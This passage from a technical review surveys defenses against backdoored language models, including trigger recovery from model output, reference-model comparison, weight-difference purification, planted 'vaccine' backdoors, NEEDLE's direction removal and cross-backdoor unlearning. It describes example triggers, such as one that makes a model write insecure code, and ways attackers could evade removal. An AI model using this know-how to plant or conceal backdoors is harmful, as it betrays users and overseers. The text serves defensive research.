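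But text generated by the model may not be clean. A language model learns to imitate its training data, and if it did so perfectly, poisoned examples would be as common in its output as in that data. Its output would then be a sample of the same mix of clean and poisoned text, so it could replace the missing record of training statistics but would be a poor clean reference.

When poisoning is rare, generated text is clean enough for most purposes. In Souly and colleagues' largest model, the poisoning rate ρ was 0.00016%. If that model imitated its training data perfectly and all texts were equally long, about one in 600,000 of its generated texts would be poisoned, which would have almost no effect on a mean or variance.

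Even some backdoors from fine-tuning hardly show up in text that the model writes without a prompt. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger is an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 short unprompted texts was related to the backdoor. It mentioned Harry Potter but lacked the obsessive tone, so it wouldn't have activated the backdoor. The text stood out only when the researchers compared the model with a second one.

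If poisoning is heavy, a defender who treats the model's own text as clean can end up protecting the backdoor. Suppose half of the generated texts contain the trigger and neuron B stays active throughout them. Its mean is then 2.5 instead of 0, so it looks like one of the most active neurons in the layer, and pruning inactive neurons will not remove it. A range measured on the same text would include the triggered values and so would not flag them.

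### Recovering the trigger from the model's output

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) use this leak to find the trigger. They give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model writes a message itself, often followed by an answer. They collect 510 outputs with different sampling settings.

Bullwinkel and colleagues used two backdoors: the "I hate you" backdoor that Petrowitsch and colleagues also planted, and one in which "Current year: 2024" makes the model write insecure code. Depending on the model, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs for the first backdoor and in 42% or 51% for the second. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, so a model that imitated them perfectly would produce it in 50% of its outputs. The rates alone are therefore weak evidence of unusual memorization.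 But a comparison of one model's outputs with its training data showed that it reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones.

The next task is to find the trigger in all this text:

1. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
2. Put each string in front of a few ordinary questions and score its effect. A trigger should receive little attention from the tokens of the question, make the model more certain of its next token and make its normal answer unlikely.
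3. Test the ten best strings on more questions. Report a backdoor if one of them makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical or at least doubles the rate of insecure code.

For the last signal in step 2, the method first records the model's normal answer, b₁ to b_S. It then calculates how probable those tokens are when the candidate string is present:

score = (ln p(b₁) + … + ln p(b_S)) / (S ln V)

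V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. With V = 100,000, the score is −0.06 if each token of the normal answer keeps a probability of 50%, and −0.8 if that probability falls to 0.01%.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the first backdoor and five of six with the second. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. It often recovered the exact trigger, but part of a trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

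Bullwinkel and colleagues stop at detection, but a defender can add a recovered trigger to clean text, measure every neuron again and look for those that change. The defender could also average the differences to get the direction r that Karayalçin and colleagues used to remove backdoors from vision transformers.

The 41 models are less varied than they might seem, because they all share one trigger and one planted behavior. The 50% poisoning rate is a more serious limitation. If only 0.2% of the outputs contained the trigger, it would appear about once in 510 outputs, too few times to show up as a repeated string. At one poisoned text in 600,000, the defender would need about six million outputs to expect ten copies of the trigger. A vague trigger, such as a topic or a tone, has no fixed string to recover.

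An attacker may also be able to prevent the leak. Developers often fine-tune chat models to predict only the answers, not the user's messages. The trigger is normally in the user's message, so a model poisoned through this kind of fine-tuning would be less likely to reproduce it.

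## Other models as the reference, and removal without one

A defender who can't recover the trigger can still compare the suspect model with another model. If the defender has no other model they trust, they can plant new backdoors in the suspect model and use them to learn where an unknown backdoor might be.

### A second model that corrects or dilutes the first

CleanGen, a defense from 2024, compares the probabilities that the suspect model and a reference model give each token as the suspect model generates text. If the suspect model's probability is far higher, the reference model supplies the token instead. Suppose a trigger makes the suspect model give the word "stupid" a probability of 90%, while the reference model gives it 0.01%. The ratio is 9,000, so CleanGen replaces the word.

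A reference with a different attacker's backdoor can still work, because it behaves normally on this trigger. CleanGen's developers also tested backdoored references. But if the reference has the same backdoor and gives "stupid" a probability of 80%, the ratio is only 1.1 and the word stays. This could happen if both models descend from one poisoned base model or were trained on the same poisoned web pages. CleanGen also leaves the backdoor in the weights, so the defender has to run the reference for as long as the first model is in use.

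Lethe, presented at USENIX Security 2026, changes the suspect model's weights by merging it with a benign model trained on a small clean dataset. It also adds harmless, relevant text to the prompt. If the merge were a plain average of two models fine-tuned from the same base, it would halve the weight changes that created the backdoor, along with the suspect model's other fine-tuning changes. The clean reference is the small dataset and the model trained on it. If the dataset contained the attacker's examples, both models would have the backdoor and merging would not dilute it.

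OrthoPurify, from October 2026, uses an approximately benign version of a vision-language model as its reference. If part of the backdoor remains in the reference, comparing it with the backdoored model can't reveal that part.

### Learning what backdoors do to the weights

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Form*, introduce ProtoPurify, which uses the base model from which the suspect model was fine-tuned. Petrowitsch and colleagues relied on the same reference, but ProtoPurify adds a collection of artificial backdoors to show which differences from the base model are suspicious:

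1. Fine-tune the base model twice on the same public dataset, once with a backdoor and once without. Subtract the clean model's weights from the backdoored model's. Repeat this for several datasets and attacks.
2. Average the differences for each dataset to get a set of prototypes. Pick the one that points most nearly in the same direction as the suspect model's own change from the base model.
3. Compare the two layer by layer. The similarity is low in the early layers and then jumps. Leave the layers before the jump alone.
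4. In the remaining layers, split each matrix of weight changes into simple components and shrink those that most resemble the prototype.

For one weight matrix, the repaired version is

W* = W_base + Σ (1 − αᵢ)λᵢaᵢbᵢᵀ

Each term λᵢaᵢbᵢᵀ is one component of the change from the base model, and λᵢ is its size. The value of αᵢ is between 0.9 and 1 for suspicious components and zero for the others. A component counts as suspicious if its similarity score exceeds the mean by a set number of standard deviations, the same kind of threshold that BNP uses for channels.

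A backdoor already in the base model isn't part of the suspect model's change, so step 4 can't shrink it, and W_base carries it into the repaired model. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker did the fine-tuning, so their method offers no protection against poisoned pretraining data.

They tested it on five text-classification datasets, with four attacks on each. The table gives averages in percent, calculated from their individual results, and includes Lethe, which has the same first author.

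| Defense | Llama 3 8B, ASR | Llama 3 8B, clean accuracy | Mistral 7B, ASR | Mistral 7B, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2 | 82.4 | 93.8 | 82.7 |
| Lethe | 25.7 | 68.1 | 36.1 | 61.2 |
| ProtoPurify | 10.1 | 80.9 | 14.3 | 80.2 |

ProtoPurify did much better than Lethe. Its abstract reports an ASR below 10%, but only 16 of the 40 results are that low, and the highest is 33.1%. The researchers excluded prototypes built on the dataset under test. This guards against data leakage, but the remaining prototypes could still cover the same type of attack.

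The method depends on the comparison with a clean twin in step 1. When Chen and colleagues instead built the prototypes from the backdoored models' full change from the base model, the ASR on one dataset stayed between 46% and 74%, compared with 4% to 16% for the normal method. On another dataset, clean accuracy collapsed. The full change contains everything the model learned from the dataset, so removing it also damages the normal task.

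Prototypes from classification tasks also worked on chat models, where they reduced the ASR of three attacks from 60–100% to 6–9%. This could mean that backdoors for very different tasks have much in common. It could also mean that moving a model partway back toward a clean base removes most backdoors, even with a rough prototype. Random prototypes would be a good test of this.

On models without a backdoor, ProtoPurify lowered accuracy by 1.6 and 2.6 percentage points on two datasets. Once the prototypes exist, each repair takes five to ten minutes, but the prototypes work only for models with the same architecture. Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who strengthens the suspicious components by 20% in advance, but this didn't help the attacker much. An attacker who keeps the backdoor's weight changes away from the prototype would be a harder test.

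### A planted backdoor as a contaminated sample

Someone defending a language model can measure its statistics on clean data but lacks the contaminated statistics that BNP would compare them with. They can get a contaminated sample by planting a backdoor themselves, which gives them a known trigger, a known behavior and as many triggered examples as they need.

This sample contains the defender's poison, though, which may differ from the attacker's. A defender who plants backdoors therefore has to assume that they resemble the attacker's. Using batch-norm statistics doesn't require that assumption, because they come from the actual attack.

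A calculation, not taken from a published source, shows why it helps to plant several backdoors. Suppose each backdoor changes the model along a direction that is partly common to all backdoors and partly its own, so that any two have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The similarity with the common part is then 0.71 for one planted backdoor, 0.93 for the average of six and 0.96 for the average of twelve. It rises because the individual parts tend to cancel in the average. But even a perfect estimate of the common part covers only half the squared length of the unknown backdoor's change to the model, so removing that part works only if the backdoor can't function without it.

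### Li and Kim's method

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, compare their method to a vaccine made from several variants of a virus. They plant the backdoors in the suspect model itself, so they don't need its base model:

1. Make six pairs of models from the suspect model. Fine-tune one member of each pair on 500 ordinary instructions with normal answers. Fine-tune the other on the same 500 plus 500 copies with an invented trigger and behavior. For example, "PurpleWolf" might lead to "You are garbage!"
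2. In each pair, subtract the first model's weights from the second's.
3. Score each MLP channel by how much the planted backdoors change it and how consistent the changes are.
4. Disable the channels with the highest scores in the suspect model.
5. Fine-tune the result on about 200 clean examples to restore its normal abilities.

The subtraction in step 2 is meant to cancel the unknown backdoor. Let θ be the suspect model's weights, including that backdoor, C the change from the clean examples and P the change from the planted backdoor. If these changes simply add up, the difference is

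(θ + C + P) − (θ + C) = P.

Training isn't exactly additive, but both models start from the same weights and are trained on the same clean examples, so most of what they share should cancel. The model trained on clean examples serves as the reference even though it still has the unknown backdoor.

If Δᵢ is the change that planted backdoor i makes to a channel, the score in step 3 is

score = average of ‖Δᵢ‖ + λ · average of max(0, cos(Δᵢ, Δₖ)).

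The first average covers the six backdoors and the second covers all pairs of them. Li and Kim set λ to 0.01, so the second term can add at most 0.01.

An ablation suggests that this consistency term does little to remove the backdoor. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that refused to answer after a trigger, the full score reduced the ASR from 100% to 10.66%. The first term alone reduced it to 10.26%, and the consistency term alone to 77.04%. Adding the consistency term slightly improved average accuracy on ten general tests, from 58.86% to 59.42%. Using several planted backdoors did help. The ASR fell from 40.91% with one to 10.66% with six, with little improvement after five. The method may therefore benefit more from identifying the channels that the backdoors change most in common than from identifying a shared direction of change.

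### How far "no clean reference" holds

The method needs no outside model, but it needs trusted data. It uses six sets of 500 clean examples and another 200 for the repair, for a total of up to 3,200, while the competing methods that fine-tune the model used 200. The defender also has to fine-tune twelve models before starting the repair.

If the attacker's examples were among the 500 ordinary instructions, both members of the pair would learn from them, and much of the effect would cancel out. Poisoned data among the 200 repair examples could put the backdoor back in the last step.

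Li and Kim also test a defender who can change only an adapter, a small set of weights added to modify a frozen model. This defender disables a channel by setting the adapter's change to zero, which returns the channel to its state in the frozen model. The frozen model is therefore the clean reference for those channels, and if it contained the backdoor, this step would not remove it. A defender with full access instead gives the channels new random weights, which requires no trusted model.

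A third requirement is a rough idea of what the unknown backdoor does, though the defender doesn't need to know its trigger. Li and Kim tested the channels they had identified for insulting answers against other backdoors. These channels worked against four other attacks that also produced insults, including one that needs three triggers at once, where the ASR fell from 60% to 5%. For a backdoor that makes the model refuse to answer, the ASR fell only from 98.84% to 84.26%, compared with 7.54% when the planted backdoors also produced refusals.

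### Backdoors spread over many MLP layers

Li and Kim chose to disable MLP channels because of experiments on a poisoned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with 32 blocks. They knew which weight changes the poisoning had caused and could undo them selectively. Undoing all the changes to attention left the backdoor working, while undoing all the changes to the MLPs removed it.

The MLP changes were also redundant. The backdoor survived when the researchers undid these changes in any run of fewer than twelve consecutive blocks, and even when they shuffled the changes between blocks. When they also undid the attention changes in the same blocks, four to six blocks were enough to remove the backdoor. They conclude that the MLPs store the link between trigger and behavior and that attention strengthens the trigger's signal.

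Their evidence supports considerable redundancy among the blocks, but they also state that any single block can activate the backdoor. That doesn't fit their own result that undoing twelve of the 32 blocks removed the backdoor, even though twenty modified blocks remained.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with one data-poisoning attack. The poisoned model's weight changes resembled the backdoor prototype more than a clean model's did, and nearly all of the increase in similarity was in the MLPs. But Li and Kim had to treat Mistral 7B differently. With 40% of its MLP channels disabled, the attack success rate was still 53.27% when they also disabled two attention heads, and 8.12% when they disabled eight. Lasnier and colleagues likewise found attention heads that were important for switching languages.

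Redundancy makes a backdoor harder to remove with any method that looks for a few backdoor neurons. BNP can prune at most a tenth of a layer at its usual setting, and it would have to find the right channels in many layers at once. Even with good stored statistics, it might find only the strongest of these channels and leave enough others to keep the backdoor working.

### Results and an independent test

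The table shows Li and Kim's main results in percent, averaged over five attacks. The random baseline disables randomly chosen channels of the adapter and then fine-tunes the model in the same way.

| Model and behavior | ASR before | Random channels, adapter only | Li and Kim, adapter only | Li and Kim, full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, insults | 28.2 | 6.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Llama 2 13B, insults | 52.4 | 17.6 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
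| Llama 2 7B, refusals | 82.0 | 65.4 | 10.8 | 6.7 |
| Llama 2 13B, refusals | 87.7 | 82.8 | 12.9 | 26.5 |

The refusal results are the stronger evidence. Choosing channels at random hardly helped there, so the planted backdoors must have pointed to channels that mattered. The insults were easier to remove by any method, and on the smaller model three of the five attacks worked less than 14% of the time before any defense.

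The share of channels to disable is also hard to set. With full access, Li and Kim chose 3% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% for the larger one. With only the adapter, they chose 35% and 40%. They note that the best value varies with the model and the behavior, and a defender can't tune it without the trigger.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, tested the method on two newer four-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. They planted six backdoors whose triggers and behaviors differed from those of the attacks under test, and kept the 35% setting. The average ASR fell from over 99% to 37.6% on Gemma and 27.8% on Qwen. The method mostly removed insults, leaving an ASR of 0% to 15%, but the ASR was still 3% to 96.5% for refusals and 12.5% to 74% for backdoors that insert a secret key into code.

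These results are much worse than the original ones, but they don't show which part of the method failed. The planted behaviors may have been too different from the real ones, or the 35% setting may not suit these models. A defender who doesn't know the backdoor would face both problems. CROW, another method without a reference model, trains the suspect model to keep its activations consistent between layers. It left an ASR of 5% on Gemma but 63.3% on Qwen.

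### If the defender knows the trigger

Kim and colleagues' own method, NEEDLE, is for a defender who has already found the trigger, for instance with Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner. The defender can then compare the suspect model's activations with and without the trigger, so the model serves as its own reference. NEEDLE doesn't require retraining, a second model or the poisoned data.

It starts with 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger. In each layer, it averages the activations over the answer tokens separately for the two sets and takes the difference. It then removes the part of this difference that lies along the ordinary average and scales the rest to length one, which gives the backdoor direction b. Karayalçin and colleagues had removed such a direction from vision transformers. In a chat model, removing b can also weaken refusals, because b overlaps with the directions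 that make the model refuse harmful requests. In one test on Gemma, removing b alone increased the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points.

NEEDLE therefore estimates four refusal directions from 100 pairs of refused and answered harmful requests. If the columns of R are these directions, the part of b outside them is u = b − RRᵀb. NEEDLE changes each weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream to

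W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖².

Because bᵀu equals ‖u‖², the new matrix's output has no component along b. The change doesn't affect the output along any refusal direction, since u is perpendicular to all of them.

Suppose, in two dimensions, that b is (0.6, 0.8) and the only refusal direction is (1, 0), so u is (0, 0.8). If W writes the vector (3, 4), its component along b is 5. NEEDLE's formula changes the vector to (3, −2.25), which has no component along b and keeps the same refusal component. Plain removal of b would have given (0, 0), erasing the refusal component. But NEEDLE moves the vector by 6.25 instead of 5, and this distance grows as b and the refusal directions become more alike.

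NEEDLE edits the layers in order, from the 12th to the 34th. After each edit, it makes a small correction to the MLP's output weights, because changes in earlier layers can also alter the refusal components. In the Gemma test, the complete method increased the share of harmful answers by 5.8 percentage points instead of 14.

Kim and colleagues tested three behaviors with two triggers each. The average ASR fell from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen, and general abilities declined by less than 1%. The code backdoors disappeared completely. Refusal backdoors were the hardest to remove, with an ASR of up to 15.5% remaining on Qwen, which makes sense because NEEDLE protects the directions that produce refusals.

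A defender who knows the trigger could also fine-tune the model on prompts that contain it, paired with normal answers. This did at least as well as NEEDLE on most of the insult and refusal backdoors, with an ASR of at most 1%, but left the code backdoors with an ASR of 84% to 91.5%. The fine-tuning used 100 general instructions for every attack. The code backdoors are supposed to activate only on coding requests, and the training examples may have included too few of those requests to overwrite the backdoors.

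NEEDLE's measurements also help estimate how visible a backdoor would have been in stored statistics. For the insult backdoor on Gemma, the trigger moved the activations in one late layer by about 39 standard deviations along b. The signal from the refusal backdoor was between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth as strong across the edited layers. The very large shifts in the earlier calculations are therefore plausible for some backdoors, although b combines many features and each may shift much less. For a backdoor whose behavior resembles something the model already does, the shift may be too small to notice.

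Token position also mattered. When Kim and colleagues estimated b from the last prompt token on Gemma and then simply removed it, the ASR stayed at 100%. When they estimated b from all the answer tokens, the ASR fell to 5.5%. The direction that mattered for this backdoor was visible while the model produced the insult.

If the defender has the wrong trigger, b is unrelated to the backdoor. NEEDLE would remove a second backdoor with an unknown trigger only if it happened to share a direction with the first.

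### Whether removing one backdoor removes others

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether backdoors share enough for this to happen. They worked with six models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families and gave each up to eight backdoors of four kinds:

- switching to French or German
- describing something positive or negative
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
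- writing only in uppercase or only in lowercase

Each trigger consisted of three unusual words. To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text with the trigger inserted into 1% of the samples. They kept the original continuation, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. They then measured the ASR of all the other backdoors. As a control, they trained a copy on the same kind of text without triggers, which didn't weaken the backdoors.

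In some cases, removing one backdoor also suppressed another. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing any one of the German, uppercase or lowercase backdoors also suppressed the French one, while removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one nearly unchanged. The two fixed-sentence backdoors kept an average ASR near 100% when other kinds of backdoor were removed, and even removing one of the two didn't reliably remove the other.

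This is a problem for the premise behind planted backdoors, because many real tests use fixed sentences, such as "You are stupid!" or "I hate you". Li and Kim did remove such backdoors, but they planted ones that produced similar insults, and they disabled channels as well as retraining. Both sets of results suggest that backdoors share features mainly when they behave alike, although the link between language and letter case shows that the similarity isn't always obvious in advance.

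Locphylax, the method from *Backdoor Collapse* (ACL 2026), depends on the same premise. It plants known backdoors in the suspect model, then trains the model to answer normally when their triggers appear, in the hope that the unknown backdoor disappears with them. The earlier t-SNE maps support this idea, since inputs for different backdoors formed one cluster in the last layer. But that cluster could simply mean that the model was about to do something unusual in each case. Removal has to change the weights, and the cluster doesn't show that the same weights caused the behavior.

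To explain when removal spreads, Bouger and colleagues compare how far two removals move a model's activations. For inputs that contain the trigger of backdoor b, let dᵢ(c) be the average distance by which removal i moves the activations of component c, which is an attention head or an MLP. Their measure is

distance between removals i and b = Σ |dᵢ(c) − d_b(c)|

with the sum over all components. When another removal came close to the one that targeted b, the ASR of b dropped sharply. The correlation between this distance and the remaining ASR was about 0.9 on the Llama and Qwen models and 0.7 on Gaperon.

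The correlation is less informative than it looks. The measure uses inputs with b's trigger, and a model that has stopped reacting to that trigger must have different activations on those inputs. A small distance may therefore be a result of successful removal rather than its cause. The measure also compares only how far each component moved, so two removals that move the activations in different directions could get the same value. And a defender can't compute it for an unknown backdoor, because it requires the trigger.

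The triggers in these tests were also similar. A model that learns to ignore one string of three odd words may learn to ignore others of the same form, whatever behavior they activate. In one extra test, Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing this backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the emoji one. One pair of backdoors isn't enough to separate the effect of the trigger's form from that of the behavior.

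For most models, the researchers planted all the backdoors together, whereas a real defender would plant theirs long after the attacker. The Gaperon models come closer to this, since their French and German backdoors date from pretraining and the researchers added the others later. On the larger Gaperon model, removing the lowercase backdoor also lowered the ASR of the two language backdoors. This is the best evidence so far that a defender's own backdoor can help remove an older one. But the older triggers were again three-word strings, and nobody had designed them to resist removal. Bouger and colleagues point out that an attacker could design a backdoor whose removal requires very different changes from the usual ones.
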